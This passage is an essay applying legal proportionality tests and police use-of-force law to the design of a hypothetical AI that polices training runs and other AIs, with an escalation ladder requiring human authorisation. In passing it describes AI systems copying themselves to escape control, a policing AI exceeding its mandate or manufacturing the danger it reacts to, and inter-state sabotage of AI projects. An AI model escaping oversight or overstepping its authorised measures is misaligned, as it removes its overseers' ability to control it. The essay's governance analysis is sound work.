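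A policing AI could therefore ignore a milder measure that worked just as well if its mandate said "narrowly tailored", but not if it said "least restrictive". A mandate could sensibly use both, with the strict test for shutdowns and the lighter one for inspections, but someone would have to decide which test applied to each action. The majority in *Paxton* distinguished the older internet law as a ban on speech and called the burden of the Texas law incidental, while Kagan thought that both laws directly burdened what adults could see. An inspection that takes a cluster of chips offline for a month would invite a similar dispute over whether it should count as a shutdown.

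### Proportionality, stage by stage

Courts in Canada, Germany, Israel and many other countries use a longer test in which finding the mildest effective measure is one stage. The standard Canadian version comes from *R v. Oakes* (1986). The government must have a pressing and substantial objective. Its measure must be rationally connected to that objective and must impair the right as little as possible. Finally, its harm must not be out of proportion to what it achieves.

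Police caught David Oakes with a small amount of hashish oil. Canadian law presumed that anyone who possessed a narcotic meant to sell it unless they could prove otherwise. The Supreme Court of Canada struck down the presumption at the rational connection stage, because having a small amount of a drug is not good evidence of dealing in it. The court therefore did not need to look for a milder law. A policing AI that treated every large collection of chips as evidence of a secret superintelligence project would fail at the same stage, even if its response were mild.

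Canadian judges later relaxed the requirement of minimal impairment. By 1995, in a case about tobacco advertising, they were willing to accept a law that fell within a range of reasonable alternatives, because legislators can't be expected to find the single mildest rule and judges aren't well placed to find it for them.

Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, set out similar stages in his book *Proportionality* (2012). He applies the condition of equal effectiveness strictly, so the harsher measure passes this stage if the milder alternative is even slightly less effective. The court then weighs the harsher measure's benefit against its harm in a final stage called proportionality in the strict sense.

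Barak had applied this reasoning in 2004, when Palestinian villagers challenged the route of Israel's separation barrier near Beit Sourik in the West Bank. Retired security officers proposed a route that would cut off less of the villagers' farmland. The military commander said their route would be less secure, and the court accepted his judgement, so his route passed the test of necessity. The court still rejected large parts of his route, because the extra security did not justify the extra harm.

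This is a useful model for a policing AI, because a measure can be wrong even if the system is right that it is the safest. If the specification only requires that no milder measure would work as well, the system has no grounds for rejecting such a measure.

Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, has tried to make the last stage more orderly with what he calls the weight formula. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

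W = (I × A × R) ÷ (I′ × A′ × R′)

The top of the fraction describes the right that the measure interferes with. I is the seriousness of the interference, A is the importance of the right in general, and R is the reliability of the evidence that the interference will happen. The bottom of the fraction gives the same three quantities for the measure's purpose, where I′ is how much the purpose would suffer if the authority did nothing. Alexy scores seriousness as 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious), and reliability as 1 (certain), ½ (plausible) or ¼ (not evidently false). The right prevails if W is above 1, and the measure may go ahead if W is below 1. If W is exactly 1, the two sides are tied and Alexy leaves the decision to the legislature's discretion.

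Suppose a policing AI proposes to delete a model's weights because an automated auditor has flagged the project, and such flags are usually wrong. Deletion is a serious and certain interference (I = 4, R = 1). The danger would be serious if real, but the evidence for it is weak (I′ = 4, R′ = ¼). If the two interests are equally important in general, W is 4, and the system may not delete the weights. Asking the developer a question is a light interference, so W is 1, a tie. Locking the weights away is a moderate interference. If a full inspection later showed that the danger was certain, W would be ½, and the system could lock them away.

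The formula makes people state which of their judgements decides the result, but the judgements are still theirs. It is also easy to break. A scale that stops at 4 gives human extinction the same score as a serious fraud. A drafter could correct for this by raising A′, the general importance of the purpose, but if A′ is 100 times A, W is only 0.04 even for deleting the weights because of the weak flag. An AI tasked with preventing extinction could approve nearly anything this way.

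### Compared with what?

Whether a measure is necessary depends on what it is compared with. Four of the nine justices in *Ashcroft* would have upheld the law, and Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for three of them, objected that the majority had made the wrong comparison. He would have compared filters alone with filters plus the law, because parents could already buy filters when Congress passed the law, and children were still seeing pornography. Filters missed some material, blocked some innocent pages, cost about $40, and did nothing for a child visiting a friend whose parents had not installed one.

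*Less restrictive but equally effective alternatives* (2004), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, makes the same criticism and adds that the majority hid a loss of protection. If filters plus the law protect children better than filters alone, striking down the law makes children less protected. That loss might well be worth accepting for the sake of free speech, but judges should acknowledge it.

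The majority answered that almost any restriction adds something to what already exists, so Breyer's comparison could justify them all. Breyer replied that a court would still have to consider burdens and alternatives.

The same disagreement would arise over a worldwide policing AI. Suppose a treaty already limits chips and admits inspectors. Adding AI surveillance would almost certainly catch a few more violations, so on Breyer's comparison it does some good, and the next question is what burdens it imposes. On the majority's comparison, the surveillance alone must work better than the treaty alone, and it might not, even if it catches violations the treaty would miss. Neither approach is satisfactory unless someone has first decided how many violations are too many.

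International trade law comes closer to requiring this. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets countries break some of its rules where "necessary" to protect health or to enforce certain other laws. *Korea–Beef* (2000) concerned a South Korean rule that made shops choose between selling domestic and imported beef. South Korea said this stopped traders from passing off cheap imports as more expensive Korean beef. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) had to decide whether Korea had a "reasonably available" alternative. It found that Korea used record checks, investigations and fines against similar frauds, such as selling meat from dairy cattle as meat from a prized native breed. Korea failed to show that these methods would be inadequate for imports.

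Korea could have said that it wanted no fraud at all, which fines would never achieve. The Appellate Body doubted that this was the aim, since eliminating fraud completely would probably require a ban on imported beef. It assumed that Korea wanted to reduce fraud considerably, which ordinary policing could do. Likewise, if an AI's mandate is to leave no chance of a rival superintelligence, only something close to a ban on computing will achieve it, and every milder measure fails by definition. A milder measure could succeed if the mandate instead stated a level of protection to be met.

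In *Brazil–Tyres* (2007), the Appellate Body rejected milder alternatives to Brazil's ban on importing retreaded tyres. Brazil had banned them because they soon become waste, and piles of waste tyres breed mosquitoes and can catch fire, releasing toxic smoke. The European Communities proposed better collection and disposal instead. The Appellate Body held that an alternative must still let a country reach its chosen level of protection and must be practical, without prohibitive costs or serious technical difficulties. Much of what the Europeans suggested was already part of Brazil's policy, and replacing one part with another would have weakened the whole. This reasoning is close to Breyer's view of filters. Brazil still lost the case because it applied the ban unevenly, letting in tyres from some of its neighbours, and because its courts had allowed imports of used tyres.

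The WTO gives countries generous freedom to choose their own level of protection, and a policing AI should probably not have it. A country answers to its own voters for the level it picks. A policing AI could make any measure count as necessary by picking a high level, so whoever writes its mandate has to set the level.

Alan Sykes, an American scholar of law and economics, argued in *The Least Restrictive Means* (2003) that the trade test is a rough kind of cost-benefit analysis. Tribunals consider how much trade a measure blocks, what the alternative would cost the regulator, and how sure they are that it would work. When the danger is grave and the alternative's effectiveness is doubtful, they are reluctant to find that it would have been enough. On this reading, "equally effective" is a less fixed standard than it appears, because a mistake about effectiveness does more harm when the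 stakes are higher. Sykes's account fits the cases fairly well. It also suggests that if a mandate leaves these factors unstated, the policing AI will still weigh them, by some rule that nobody wrote down.

### The clever judge and the perfect alternative

Judges who dislike a law can nearly always think of a milder one. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote in 1979 that a judge would be "unimaginative indeed" if he could not, and Breyer quoted him in *Ashcroft*. With enough money the government could give every family a free computer with a good filter, but Breyer thought the Constitution could not require the government to disprove such "magic solutions".

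Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in *Holt* that officials have to refute only the alternatives the other side raises, not every conceivable one. Under a similar WTO rule, the complaining country names the alternatives, and the defending country has to show why they would not work or are not reasonably available. These rules keep the list of alternatives short and leave it to a party with a reason to look hard for them.

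The courts' methods work less well for a policing AI, because the target of a secret inspection may not know about it until it is over, and so cannot suggest a gentler one. An AI could generate a thousand alternatives in a few minutes, which no prison warden could do, but it could also produce a thousand plausible reasons for rejecting them. A second system assigned to argue for the target might help, as long as it did not share the first one's blind spots. A list of standard alternatives that humans write in advance might help too.

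The opposite problem is that courts may hardly ever accept a milder measure as a substitute, because harsh measures are usually at least a little more effective. David Bilchitz, a South African constitutional lawyer, pointed out in *Necessity and Proportionality* (2014) that the necessity stage will rule out almost nothing if an alternative must be exactly as effective, and almost everything if judges accept any milder measure with some effect. He proposed a middle course in which a court considers every alternative that achieves the purpose in a real and substantial way, then judges whether one of them strikes a better balance between effectiveness and harm.

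Eva Brems and Laurens Lavrysen ran into the same difficulty in *"Don't Use a Sledgehammer to Crack a Nut"* (2015), their study of the European Court of Human Rights. The court looks for less restrictive means in some cases but not others. They wanted it to do so more consistently, but few measures would fail the test if the court strictly required alternatives to be equally effective.

Barak would reply that the strict version separates two questions. The first, whether another measure works as well, is mostly factual, and experts can help answer it. The second, whether a small loss of security is worth a large gain in freedom, is a value judgement and belongs in the final stage, where everyone can see it. Under Bilchitz's version, judges make some of that value judgement earlier, as part of the necessity test, where they can more easily disguise it.

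Either approach may work for courts, because a sensible judge will often reach the same result with both, but the choice matters more for a machine. A strict requirement of equal effectiveness, used alone, would rule out the gentler, two-stage version of Anthropic's classifier. Bilchitz's test would allow it, and so would Barak's, at the last stage. The American test has no separate stage for weighing, so American judges can reach that kind of result only by finding that the milder measure works just as well, which is more or less what Breyer accused them of doing.

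A specification should therefore either include a final weighing, as Barak does, or say how much effectiveness a milder measure may give up. The final weighing seems better for the gravest measures, because someone must openly defend the trade-off. A fixed limit on lost effectiveness is more practical for routine checks that happen thousands of times an hour.

### Applying the test to AI agents

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this test to AI policy. It proposes that online platforms should restrict AI agents acting for a user only in proportion to concrete risks. At present, a shopping site can secretly block such an agent along with every other bot. Under the proposal, any restriction would have to meet Barak's standard of proportionality, and the platform would have to disclose what it blocks and why.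 The agent would have to identify itself as authorised.

The proposal lists good and bad reasons for platforms to restrict agents. Platforms could do so to limit the load on their servers, prevent fraud or protect other people's privacy. They could not do so to keep customers locked in or hold off competitors, even if they called it security. The same rule would be valuable for AIs that police other AIs, since a leading developer that ran one would have an interest in finding its rivals dangerous.

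The proposal's rule on evidence transfers less easily. Pattison and colleagues exclude speculative "what if" scenarios and would accept only evidence of actual incidents or test results that show a credible way for harm to occur. There will be no record of past incidents for the first rogue superintelligence. Test results could fill some of the gap, but a strict reading of the rule might stop a policing AI from acting in the case it exists to handle.

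A deeper difficulty with borrowing from courts is timing. Judges mostly review what officials have done or decided, and they take years. Holt's prison turned him down in July 2011, and he won in January 2015. A policing AI would act first, perhaps within seconds. Courts can freeze a measure while they consider it. Temporary orders let Holt keep his beard for part of that time, and nobody was prosecuted under the law in *Ashcroft* while the case went on. But freezing a measure works only when waiting is safe, and it isn't safe when a model is copying itself to other computers. Reviewing the decision afterwards does little for a developer whose only copy of the weights is gone. Police officers also have to act before a judge can review the decision, which is why the law gives them separate rules for force and searches.

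Courts also separate the official who has to justify a measure from the judge who hears the justification. A policing AI that ran the whole test internally would fill both roles.

### A form to fill in

A drafter can still use the courts' questions in advance. No standard form exists for this, and the one below is an illustration based on the cases above. Its example uses the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A developer has declared a 20-day run that will use half that amount. On day 10, power readings suggest that the chips have been working at twice the declared rate, which would bring the run to the limit on day 20. The policing AI proposes to halt the run.

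| Field | What the entry must say | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The harm, the level of protection, and what acting on this target would add | Keep this run below 10²⁴ operations |
| Alternatives considered | Milder measures from a dated list, alone and combined, plus any the target suggests | Ask for the logs; rerun part of the job to check it (two days); slow the chips to the declared rate |
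| Effectiveness standard | How much protection a milder measure may give up | None: the check must finish before the run can reach the limit |
| Burden measure | Whose losses count, and in what units | Days of delay for the developer and for anyone sharing the chips; secrets exposed |
| Burden of proof | Who must show what, and what happens if nobody can | The AI must show that each alternative would fail; otherwise it uses the mildest one that might work |
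| Reviewer | Who can overrule the AI, and when | A human inspector before any halt; an independent panel within a week |

The list of alternatives needs a date because the available alternatives change. By the time *Ashcroft* reached the Supreme Court, the trial judge's findings were five years old, and the number of computers connected to the internet had grown about sixfold. AI is changing faster than the internet did then, so a method of checking training runs that is impractical now may become practical within months.

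On day 10, the halt fails the test because rerunning part of the job takes two days and the run is ten days from the limit. On day 19, a rerun would finish a day too late. Slowing the chips to the declared rate would double the remaining time to two days, just enough for the rerun, though a hurried system might overlook this option and conclude that it had to stop the run. A drafter who finds that margin too thin can require a wider one in the effectiveness standard, and the policing AI would then have to slow the chips sooner.

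## Ordering the measures: what police law and practice teach

In 1879 the Berlin police made a rule to protect the view of a war memorial on the Kreuzberg, a hill near the city. New buildings nearby could not be tall enough to hide the memorial or block the view from its foot, and the police would settle the details case by case. When the police refused to let one landowner build a four-storey apartment building, he sued. On 14 June 1882 the Prussian Higher Administrative Court struck down the rule because protecting views was not the job of the police.

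The court relied on a clause in the Prussian legal code of 1794, which gave the police the task of preserving public peace, security and order and of averting imminent danger to the public or any of its members. The interior ministry had read "order" to mean the common good as a whole, but the court pointed out that the clause's drafters had considered adding public prosperity to the list and decided against it. A grossly ugly building might count as a disturbance, but a slightly worse view did not, so the state would have to pass a law if it wanted to protect views.

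*Kreuzbergerkenntnis*, Durner's short commentary on the case, describes the older idea of "good police" that the ruling helped to end. Under that idea, the authorities looked after every part of people's welfare and would put a baker in the pillory for selling undersized rolls. Judges had decided nearly the same dispute in a similar way two years earlier, so the ruling was less surprising than its fame suggests. In later cases, the court defined what counts as a danger, whom the police may act against and how strong their measures may be.

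The people drafting a policing AI's rules could sensibly work in the same order, because even the mildest measure is improper if it serves a purpose outside the mandate. For example, a system meant to keep training runs under a limit should not even ask a developer about its staff's politics.

### How strict the rule on force should be

Even when police have a proper purpose, the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), a set of guidelines for governments, limit the force they may use. Officers should try non-violent means first as far as possible, and may use force only when those means have failed or are "without any promise" of working. They may fire at people only in a few situations, chiefly to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and may shoot to kill only when strictly unavoidable to protect life.

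Under the guidelines, governments should also give officers as wide a range of means as possible, including non-lethal weapons, and consider shields and bullet-proof vests to reduce officers' need for any weapon. Designers of a policing AI could easily overlook this. An officer with only a voice and a gun will sometimes have to shoot because nobody supplied anything in between. Likewise, if a policing AI can only send a message or cut the power to a data centre, cutting the power will often be the least restrictive means that works. Somebody has to build milder measures beforehand, and a mandate could require this.

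European law sets a stricter test for force that may kill. The European Convention on Human Rights allows such force only when it is no more than "absolutely necessary" for one of a few purposes, such as defending someone from violence. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights said this test is stricter than the ordinary test of whether a restriction is "necessary in a democratic society".

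The case arose in March 1988, when British special forces soldiers shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) in Gibraltar. The soldiers' superiors had told them that the three had planted a car bomb, that any of them could set it off by pressing a button, and that they would probably do so if challenged. When the suspects made sudden movements, the soldiers fired until they were sure that none of them could press a button. One man had sixteen bullet wounds. The three turned out to have no weapons, no detonator and no bomb in the car, although they controlled a large store of explosives in Spain.

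The judges accepted that the soldiers honestly believed they had to shoot, and did not fault them for it. They nonetheless found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had broken the Convention because of how the authorities had run the operation. Officers had the suspects' photographs and an arrest team near the border, yet they let all three suspects into Gibraltar. A soldier who looked briefly at the car from outside reported a "suspect car bomb", which meant little more than that he couldn't rule one out, but the soldiers who fired were told there was definitely a bomb. The army had also trained them to keep shooting until a suspect was dead.

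The nine dissenting judges thought that the majority was relying on hindsight. If the police had stopped the suspects at the border, they might not have had enough evidence to hold them, and releasing them would have warned the IRA. They argued that with so many lives at risk, the authorities had to plan for the worst case. This is a fair defence of the decision not to stop the suspects at the border, but a weaker defence of presenting a guess to the soldiers as fact.

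A policing AI built from several parts could easily repeat that mistake. Suppose an auditing model flags a training run, and most such flags are wrong. If the part that chooses the measure receives only the words "forbidden run", it will choose as if the violation were certain. Every handover should therefore include the probability of a violation and the evidence for it. *McCann* also shows the risk of relying on the text of a mandate. The soldiers' written rules of engagement closely reflected the legal standard, but their training conflicted with it. A policing AI could likewise have an excellent mandate and still have learned in training that stopping things earns a reward.

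American law gives police more latitude. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who urgently needed orange juice, hurried out of a shop in Charlotte, North Carolina, because too many people were ahead of him. A police officer found this suspicious and stopped the car as a friend drove him away. Other officers handcuffed Graham, ignored the friend's explanation and threw him headfirst into a police car, and at some point his foot was broken. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court held that force is lawful if it is "objectively reasonable" to an officer on the scene, whatever the officer's motives. It sent the case back to the lower courts to apply that test.

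FLETC's *The “No 20/20 Hindsight” Rule*, a page from the centres that train American federal officers, quotes the court's remark that the reasonableness test is "not capable of precise definition or mechanical application". That makes the test awkward to apply to a machine. A judge can picture what a sensible, well-trained officer would have done in the same situation, but a policing AI has few colleagues to compare it with, and copies of the same model would mostly agree with it.

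In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that courts judging a police shooting must consider what led up to it. Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, had stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid road tolls. When Barnes began to drive away, Felix jumped onto the sill of the moving car. Two seconds later he fired the first of two shots, and Barnes died. The lower courts considered only those two seconds, when Felix was clinging to the car and plainly in danger, and ruled for him. The justices rejected this approach, saying that the inquiry "has no time limit."

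Earlier events can help either side. In a previous case, the justices excused officers who shot at a car that had almost stopped, partly because its driver had just spent five minutes fleeing, at times at more than 100 miles per hour. A developer that has already hidden two training runs likewise deserves less benefit of the doubt about a third. But in *Barnes* the justices did not decide whether it counts against an officer that he created the danger himself, as Felix arguably did by jumping onto the car. A policing AI could also create the danger it reacts to, for example by secretly cutting off a developer's AI agents from their files and then treating their attempts to get around the block as an escape.

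For a policing AI, "absolutely necessary" is the better standard for irreversible actions, and "reasonable" is probably enough for a question or a brief check. Under either standard, a reviewer needs the record of the whole encounter, starting with the first suspicious reading.

### The judge who can always think of something milder

American courts apply the least restrictive means rule to some laws that burden speech or religion, but they refuse to apply it to police searches. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Sharpe* (1985) gives the main reason. A highway patrolman stopped an overloaded pickup truck that a drug agent had been following, and held its driver for about 20 minutes until the agent arrived and smelled marijuana. A lower court thought that was too long. The justices disagreed, and observed that a "creative judge" looking back can almost always imagine an alternative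 way for the police to have reached their goal. They asked instead whether the police were unreasonable in failing to recognise or pursue that alternative.

Four years later, in *United States v. Sokolow*, the U.S. Supreme Court added that a duty to use the least intrusive means would make it harder for police to decide on the spot. The suspect in that case had been about to get into a taxi.

There was no such hurry in *Ontario v. Quon* (2010). The police department of Ontario, California, had a contract that allowed each officer's pager 25,000 characters a month. To find out whether this limit was too low for work, the department read two months of messages from the pager of Sergeant Jeff Quon, who had repeatedly exceeded it. Some revealed intimate details of his life. A lower court listed milder options. The department could have warned Quon that it would read the next month's messages,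 asked him to count the characters himself, or let him black out the personal parts.

The U.S. Supreme Court (2010) upheld the search and again declined to require the least intrusive one, repeating an earlier warning that such a rule could put "insuperable barriers" in the way of almost any search. The lower court's alternatives also might not have worked as well. A man who knows that his employer will read his messages next month may write different ones, and asking him to do the counting means trusting his count. Asking a developer to report its own chip use likewise means trusting its report.

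Some lawyers would have preferred the stricter rule. In *The Fourth Amendment in the Balance*, Strossen (1988) argued for asking about the least intrusive alternative in order to weigh searches accurately. The Justice Department (1988) told the court in a brief that federal drug agents are instructed to prefer the least intrusive method of investigation, though the law does not require it.

That difference between an instruction beforehand and a judgment afterwards matters for a policing AI. The courts object to a judge inventing, at leisure, an option that an officer had no time to think of. A policing AI can list its options before it acts, estimate how each would turn out, and save the list and the estimates. A reviewer then only has to check whether the system passed over a milder option that it expected to work, or left out one that its instructions told it to consider, and doesn't have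 to invent options in hindsight.

Even human officers have less excuse for delay when they have time to prepare. In a 1983 case that *Sharpe* discusses, agents held an airline passenger's luggage for 90 minutes while they took it to a drug-sniffing dog. They had known for hours when he would land and could have had a dog waiting, so the justices found the delay unreasonable. Large training runs take weeks, so a policing AI that watches them will usually have similar notice. It should have the resources for its checks ready, such as spare chips for rerunning part of a job.

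The objection is still partly right. A policing AI and the AI it confronts may both be acting in fractions of a second, which leaves no time for a long comparison of measures. The policing AI's forecasts may also be wrong, in which case the saved list will show a careful choice among badly predicted outcomes. A mandate could therefore limit the search to a standard list of measures and a set time, perhaps a second for a model that is copying itself and a day for a declared training run. Reviewers should judge the choice by what the system knew or could have checked in that time.

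Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result in *Sharpe* but thought the majority had neglected why the law lets police stop people on mere suspicion, which is that such a stop is a very small intrusion. In his view, a more intrusive stop can be illegal even when it lasts no longer than the investigation requires. Applied to a policing AI, this would mean that weak evidence limits how severe a measure the system may use, even if nothing milder would work.

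### How near the danger must be

The Prussian clause of 1794 already referred to impending danger. Modern German police law normally requires a "concrete danger", meaning a particular situation in which harm is sufficiently likely in the foreseeable future unless someone intervenes. The worse the possible harm, the less likely it has to be. An undeclared job running on a known cluster and approaching a legal limit might well be a concrete danger, but a general fear that somebody might misuse large clusters of chips would not.

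Germany has loosened this requirement in two steps. In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court, reviewing the federal police's powers against terrorism, accepted that police could begin surveillance without foreseeing a particular attack if a person's own behaviour made it likely that he or she would soon commit one. In 2017 Bavaria put a similar idea into its general police law under the name "impending danger". Despite its name, an impending danger is further off than a concrete one. Besides surveillance, Bavaria let its police order people to stay away from certain places or, for the gravest threats, make them wear electronic tags.

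The federal judges had allowed the looser standard only for surveillance, but Bavaria extended it to measures that restrict what a person can do. A policing AI's mandate could keep the judges' limit. An early suspicion about a developer would let the system observe, ask questions and perhaps inspect, but only a concrete danger would let it interfere with a run.

Urgency is harder to measure for AI than for bombs. The harm from a stolen model might come two years after the theft, but nobody can recall the copies once they have spread, so the last good moment to act is before the theft. A rule that allowed action only when the harm was imminent would allow it too late. It seems better to measure the time left until the available measures stop working, which in Gibraltar would have drawn attention to the border.

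Anyone who wants to strike early can claim that it is the last chance to act, as governments have done to defend preventive wars. A policing AI should therefore have to name the event after which milder measures would fail and give its expected date, so that a reviewer can later check whether the event was real. For example, "The developer will publish the weights on Friday" would be specific enough, but "Capabilities are advancing quickly" would not.

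A mandate can probably adopt the strict rule in the United Nations guidelines and allow the destruction of hardware or weights only when there is an imminent threat to life. A suspended system is not getting closer to causing harm, so there is usually time to find out whether destruction is necessary. This only works if the suspension holds, which it might not against a very capable model.

### Whether tighter rules change what officers do

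The best-known test of stricter rules on force took place in New York. Until August 1972, the city's police could shoot wherever state law allowed it, including to defend life or stop a fleeing felon. The department then adopted much narrower rules and began reviewing shootings. In *Administrative interventions on police shooting discretion*, Fyfe (1979) used the department's reports from 1971 to 1975 to compare shootings before and after the change. The number of officers who fired in an average week fell by roughly 30%. Shots at fleeing suspects fell the most, and officers did not become more likely to be hurt or killed.

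This was a comparison over time in a single city, so something else may have contributed. The department also brought in the rules and the reviews together, which makes it impossible to separate their effects. The long trend is even more striking. According to a fact sheet from the International Association of Chiefs of Police (IACP), New York officers fired 2,510 shots in 1972 and an average of 343 a year from 2008 to 2010. But this trend is harder to interpret, because crime, training and the city changed a great deal in those decades.

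Comparisons between cities support the same conclusion. Fyfe (1988), in *Police Shooting*, found that conditions outside the departments did not explain why police in ten large jurisdictions shot people at such different rates, but that departments' policies and philosophies seemed to matter. Much of the earlier gap in shooting rates between New York and Philadelphia came from shootings in which officers apparently had a choice. This is encouraging for a ladder of measures, because stricter conditions for using force should prevent the optional uses.

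Like rules, training may reduce the use of force. In Louisville, Kentucky, Robin Engel and colleagues (2022) studied a course that teaches officers to slow down encounters and talk to people in crisis. Every police division took the course, but in random order, so the researchers could compare trained divisions with those still waiting. Incidents of force fell by about 28%, injuries to members of the public by 26% and injuries to officers by 36%. This is stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, but it comes from one department, and officers wrote the reports used to count incidents.

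None of this proves that an AI would respond the same way. Fear, habit and colleagues' opinions affect whether a human officer follows a rule, while software can sometimes make a forbidden measure impossible. In *Assessing the Impact of Administrative Policy on Use of Deadly Force*, a study of the Philadelphia police, White separates rules about when officers may shoot from rules about whether they carry a gun at all. The second type matters most when officers are off duty. For a policing AI, it would mean withholding the digital keys needed to delete weights or shut down a cluster until someone has approved their use, which is safer than giving the AI the keys and telling it to use them carefully.

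### A ladder for a policing AI

The illustrative ladder below draws on these rules, but its time limits are guesses. The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and the ladder assumes a similar mandate.

| Measure | Trigger | Who authorises it | Longest duration | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | A registered cluster is in use | The mandate itself | As long as the cluster runs; raw readings kept for 30 days | Delete the readings |
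| Ask | A reading that the declared job does not explain | The AI | Three days for an answer | Close the query and record that it is closed |
| Inspect | No answer, or an answer that does not fit the readings | The AI, after telling a human inspector | Seven days | Return or delete all copies; no remedy for secrets already seen |
| Warn | A breach is more likely than not | A human inspector | Lapses after 14 days | Retract it to everyone who received it |
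| Slow | A breach is likely before the developer will comply | A human inspector | Seven days | Restore full speed; pay for the delay if the AI was wrong |
| Suspend | A concrete danger that slowing would not prevent | A human inspector; the AI alone for one hour in an emergency | Seven days | Resume from the last saved copy; pay for the delay if the AI was wrong |
| Seize | A confirmed breach, and a developer that evades suspension | An independent panel | 90 days | Return hardware and weights from sealed storage |
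| Destroy | An imminent threat to life that seizure cannot contain | The panel and a court, both in favour | Permanent | None; only compensation |

The developer that declared a 20-day run using half the limit seems, by day 10, to be working at twice the declared rate. The AI asks the developer for an explanation. By day 13 the developer hasn't answered, so the AI tells an inspector and reruns part of the job, which takes two days and confirms the suspicion. On day 15 the inspector approves a warning that gives the developer three days to slow down. If it hasn't slowed down by day 18, the run will have used 90% of the limit. Slowing the run to the declared rate would then let it finish on day 20 as planned, at 95%. The AI would have to suspend the run only if the developer found a way around the slowdown or kept going after day 20.

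The triggers follow Marshall's idea of a ceiling. The evidence determines the highest measure the AI may use, and the least restrictive means rule then requires the mildest measure within that ceiling that would work. An unexplained reading alone can never justify a suspension, even if the developer ignores the question and inspectors can't get into the building. This is a real drawback, and a drafter who finds it unacceptable should lower the trigger openly rather than leave the AI to persuade itself that its evidence is stronger than it is.

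A formal warning comes after an inspection here, although it does less to the target, because issuing one means telling the developer, and perhaps its customers and investors, that the developer is probably breaking the law. That requires better evidence than a visit does. The order of the rows is only a default, and other steps could also change places. For example, a week of inspection that exposes a valuable secret may do more harm than an hour's suspension.

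Each measure expires, and the AI goes back to observing, unless the authoriser renews it for new reasons. If measures did not expire, a temporary one could turn into something harsher without anyone deciding that it should. *Sharpe* recognised that a brief stop which goes on indefinitely must at some point become an arrest. In the same way, five one-week suspensions together amount to a seizure, so a mandate should add them up and require the approval that a seizure would need.

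How easily someone can undo a measure depends partly on preparation. Developers usually save copies of a model during training, so a suspended run can resume from the last copy with little lost work. If the policing AI cuts the power before a save, it may destroy hours or days of computing. A seizure is reversible only if somebody keeps the hardware and weights secure and intact. An inspector cannot unlearn a secret, which is one more reason for the AI-assisted evaluation that Carlsmith suggests.

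The United Nations guidelines add two duties that a ladder alone leaves out. Officers who injure or kill someone must promptly tell their superiors, who in serious cases must ensure that a detailed report reaches the authorities in charge of administrative and judicial review. The people affected must have access to an independent process, including the courts. Following orders is no defence for officers who knew an order was plainly unlawful and had a reasonable chance to refuse it. Similarly, the part of a policing AI that carries out a measure should check the authorisation for itself and refuse to act without it.

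### A ladder for states that sabotage each other

A very different ladder already exists for conflicts between governments. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power will let a rival race to build a superintelligence that could dominate it or escape control. Each will threaten to sabotage the other's project, which should deter both from trying to build one. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

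Hendrycks and colleagues' ladder starts with espionage against a developer's offices, staff devices and messages. The second step is covert sabotage, which includes stealing a model's weights, degrading its training and making its chips fail more often. The third is open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, including deleting code. The fourth is physical attacks on the same places, which they think are probably unnecessary. The last is attacks on many data centres at once and threats against things unrelated to AI.

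This ladder ranks measures by how visible and provocative they are, while a police ladder ranks them by what they do to the target, so the two can produce quite different orders. Theft of weights is on a low rung here because it is quiet, though nobody can reverse it. Secretly spoiling a training run is on the same rung, though it could waste months of work and leave the developer trusting a faulty model, which seems to conflict with the aim of making AI safer. A developer that doesn't know about a measure also has no chance to comply or complain.

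The ladder has no steps for asking or warning a particular developer, and it doesn't specify who must authorise each action, how long it may last or how to step back from it. These gaps are understandable between rival states, since no one has authority over both and each government decides for itself when the other has gone too far. A policing AI that worked for one of them would be in the same position, even if its own rules ordered its measures carefully.

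Still, the strategy includes some restraint. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in advance on what each rung means, so that neither mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They propose building data centres far from cities and using inspections so that states can leave ordinary consumer services alone. They also recommend developing more kinds of cyberattack so that nobody has to resort to missiles. This resembles the United Nations' advice to equip police with more than guns, though it also makes sabotage easier to begin.

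Deterrence conflicts with a duty to start gently. A government that knows its rival must first ask, then inspect and then warn can use the time to finish its project or hide it, whereas a frightening threat might prevent the project from starting. The argument for threats is strong where the enforcer has no reliable way to stop a run except by breaking something. It is much weaker where chips need regular permission to keep working, as in Aguirre's proposal, because the enforcer can suspend a run quickly and reliably without threatening to destroy anything. Anyone who wants a policing AI to escalate slowly should therefore build those controls first.

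### When to skip a rung

A ladder of measures need not require trying each one in turn. Under the United Nations guidelines, officers may skip a milder means that has no promise of working. They must give a clear warning before they shoot, and enough time for the person to obey, unless doing so would put someone at serious risk or would be clearly pointless.

The clearest reason for a policing AI to skip a milder step is urgency. If a model is copying itself to other computers, a question with a three-day deadline is useless, and the AI should suspend whatever it can reach. Secrecy is another good reason. A developer asked about a hidden cluster may move the chips overnight, so the AI should be able to inspect without notice. But a reason to skip one step is rarely a reason to skip them all. The risk that a developer will move its chips justifies a surprise inspection, but not destroying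 the chips.

Suspension differs from the other measures because it can give the AI time to take the steps it missed. After an emergency halt, the AI can ask the developer for an explanation, inspect the run, and release it if the answer is good. The one-hour limit in the table would require the AI to involve a human inspector almost at once. But suspension can do harm if the halted system is running part of a hospital, or is itself monitoring other AIs for danger. A register of systems that must not stop suddenly would help, provided that developers could not put all their systems on it.

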